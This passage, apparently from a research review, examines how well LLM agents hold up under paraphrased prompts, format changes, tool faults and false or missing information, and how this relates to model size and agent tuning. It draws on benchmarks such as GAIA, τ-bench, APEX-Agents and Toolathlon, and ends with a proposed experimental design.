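None of these models had agent tuning, and the main results score the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a model couldn't lose points for an unreadable reply. Sensitivity to format can therefore exist before agent tuning. A classifier could also identify the format from Llama 2 7B's internal state at least 98% of the time. Similarly, the hidden states of Aissi and colleagues' untuned models clustered by layout.

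### Reworded requests to stronger agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 commercial models released between 2024 and 2026. To measure prompt robustness, they divided accuracy on paraphrased requests by accuracy on the original ones and capped the result at 1. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing words and typing errors. They used the same ratio to measure robustness to tool faults and to changes in the format of data and tool definitions.

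The table gives results for five of the models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The figures come from three Princeton pages of the study's online results, titled *Benchmark: GAIA*, *Provider: Google* and *Agent: GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool faults | Changed formats | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
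| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Across all 15 models, the ratio for changed formats never fell below 0.91, and only one model scored below 0.95 with tool faults. The ratio for paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1.00.

The fault test was mild, though. In the published pseudocode, the program triggers a fault in 20% of calls but retries the call itself up to three times. The chance of success is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. This may help explain why tool failures did so much more harm in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

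More accurate agents were somewhat more robust to paraphrased prompts. The seven models that solved more than half of the GAIA questions kept 86% of their accuracy on average, and the other eight kept 78%. But one model with an accuracy of 34.4% lost none of it, and one with 68.5% lost almost a quarter. The correlation between accuracy and prompt robustness is about 0.4, which could be due to chance with 15 models.

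Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size, but they grouped the models into efficient, frontier and reasoning types rather than by number of parameters. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the efficient models, had the highest GAIA accuracy of all 15, so these types are a poor measure of size.

The ratio can also make a weak agent look better than it is. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a perfect ratio of 1.00 for a small model from 2024, with an accuracy of 20.5%. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a ratio of 0.87 for a much stronger model, with an accuracy of 60.3%. GPT-5.2 would therefore still solve over half of the tasks after paraphrasing. Claude 3 Haiku solved only about five of the 26 tasks before paraphrasing, and these may have been easy under any wording.

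Most of the newer models handled paraphrases better on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent has few valid actions, whereas an agent on the open web may begin a different search if it reads a question slightly differently. If so, a model's robustness in a narrow simulated environment poorly predicts its robustness elsewhere.

### False, missing and irrelevant information

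Xu and colleagues made larger changes. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier in the task, or the tool definitions and the format of tool results. Each alteration removed necessary information, added irrelevant information, or replaced true information with false, which makes 12 combinations. When information was missing, the agent could ask for it.

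They tested every combination on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. The table orders the ten models by score on Artificial Analysis' general index.

| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, before → after | Loss | Toolathlon, before → after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
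| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
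| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

Every model performed worse on both benchmarks. The three with the highest index scores lost less than half as much as the others on average, but across all the models, the relationship between index score and performance loss wasn't statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models are one index point apart, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

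Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each "before" score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, so its standard error can be as high as 10 percentage points. A "before" score that is high by chance exaggerates the loss, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had both the highest "before" score on APEX-Agents and the largest loss there.

Xu and colleagues also examined 67 changes to the tools given to Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding one that didn't exist. They conclude that the smallest edit did the most damage, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each of the other drops is a net loss of one task.

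The edit also changed the description's meaning. In one example, the new description falsely stated that a tool could read only certain types of file. This would not have affected a model that relied only on the tool's name. If the result holds up, it suggests that Hunyuan-3-High relied on the description rather than on a familiar name.

Strong agents may be poor at detecting such errors. In 27 of 30 failures that Xu and colleagues inspected, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never flagged a possible problem, and in 13 it used a false value in its later work. A developer who switched to a larger model to fix prompt overfitting could still face this problem.

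### Three effects of size

A larger model may be a better agent before tuning, lose less ability during tuning, or follow its instructions more closely. Any of these could raise its score under a new prompt, but the practical consequences differ. If the whole advantage came from a better starting model, for instance, the tuning recipe would still need fixing.

Kim and colleagues' household tests show that a better starting model can matter a lot. Even when goals used synonyms for objects, untuned Qwen3-14B succeeded about seven times as often as untuned Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model looks more fragile in points, since the synonyms lowered its score by 46 points and the 7B model's by only 18, but less fragile in proportion, since it kept 41% of its score and the 7B model kept 20%. The models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference.

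The evidence on whether tuning damages large models too is mixed. Training on agent records alone severely hurt *AgentTuning*'s 7B and 13B models on held-out tasks but improved its 70B model. In *AgentRefine*, however, a 70B model tuned with Agent-FLAN's recipe scored 5.5% on ScienceWorld, against 42.2% for the plain 70B Instruct model. An unsuitable recipe can evidently harm a large model as well. The results may differ partly because *AgentTuning* started from Llama 2, whose 70B chat version was already a weak agent, so tuning had little ability to damage. Some of the gap in *AgentRefine* may also come from Meta's own instruction training, which the study's tuned 8B models lacked and its tuned 70B model may have lacked too.

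A model that reads its instructions better can score lower. When Chen, Chen and Kong told Qwen3 models to use a key that the scorer rejected, the 14B model's score fell more than the 8B model's, perhaps because the 14B model followed the instruction more often. A fair test of reading must reward models for following instructions, as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves do. But they ran that test on a 7B and an 8B model from different families, so the results can't show the effect of size.

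### 7B against 13B

Direct comparisons between 7B and 13B or 14B models are scarce, and each leaves out something important.

| Study | Models | Change | What the comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Punctuation, spacing, capitals, numbering | Agent tasks and agent tuning |
| Zeng and colleagues (*AgentTuning*) | Llama 2 7B and 13B | New tasks | Reworded prompts |
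| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B | Synonyms in the goal | Models of one generation, and a tuned 14B model |
| Chen, Chen and Kong | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Instructions about format | Agent tuning |

Most evidence about tuned 13B agents still comes from Llama 2. In *AgentTuning*, the 7B and 13B models showed almost the same pattern, and only the 70B model differed. This is reason to doubt that doubling a small model's size changes much. However, Llama 2 models were such poor agents before tuning that the result may not apply to Qwen3.

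A fair comparison would use two sizes from one generation, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and tune both on the same records for the same number of passes. The experimenter would choose each size's learning rate using tasks separate from the test, since a rate that suits one size may damage the other. The experimenter would then test both tuned models and both untuned ones on the same original and reworded prompts, with the same decoding settings and a scorer that accepts equivalent keys. A further test, in which the new instructions change the right answer, would separately measure whether the models read those instructions.

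Training each model size several times would also matter, because one unlucky run could look like an effect of size. With reinforcement learning, the experimenter must decide whether to give both models the same number of attempts or the same amount of computation, because the larger model uses more computation per attempt.

Such a study would need more tasks than most agent benchmarks contain. With Miller's illustrative values, ten runs on the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's unseen split can detect a difference of about 9 points between two models. The study would have to compare the tuned model's lead at two sizes and under two prompts, which involves four such differences. If these differences vary independently, the smallest detectable effect doubles to about 18 points. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 450 tasks, more than three times as many as the split contains.
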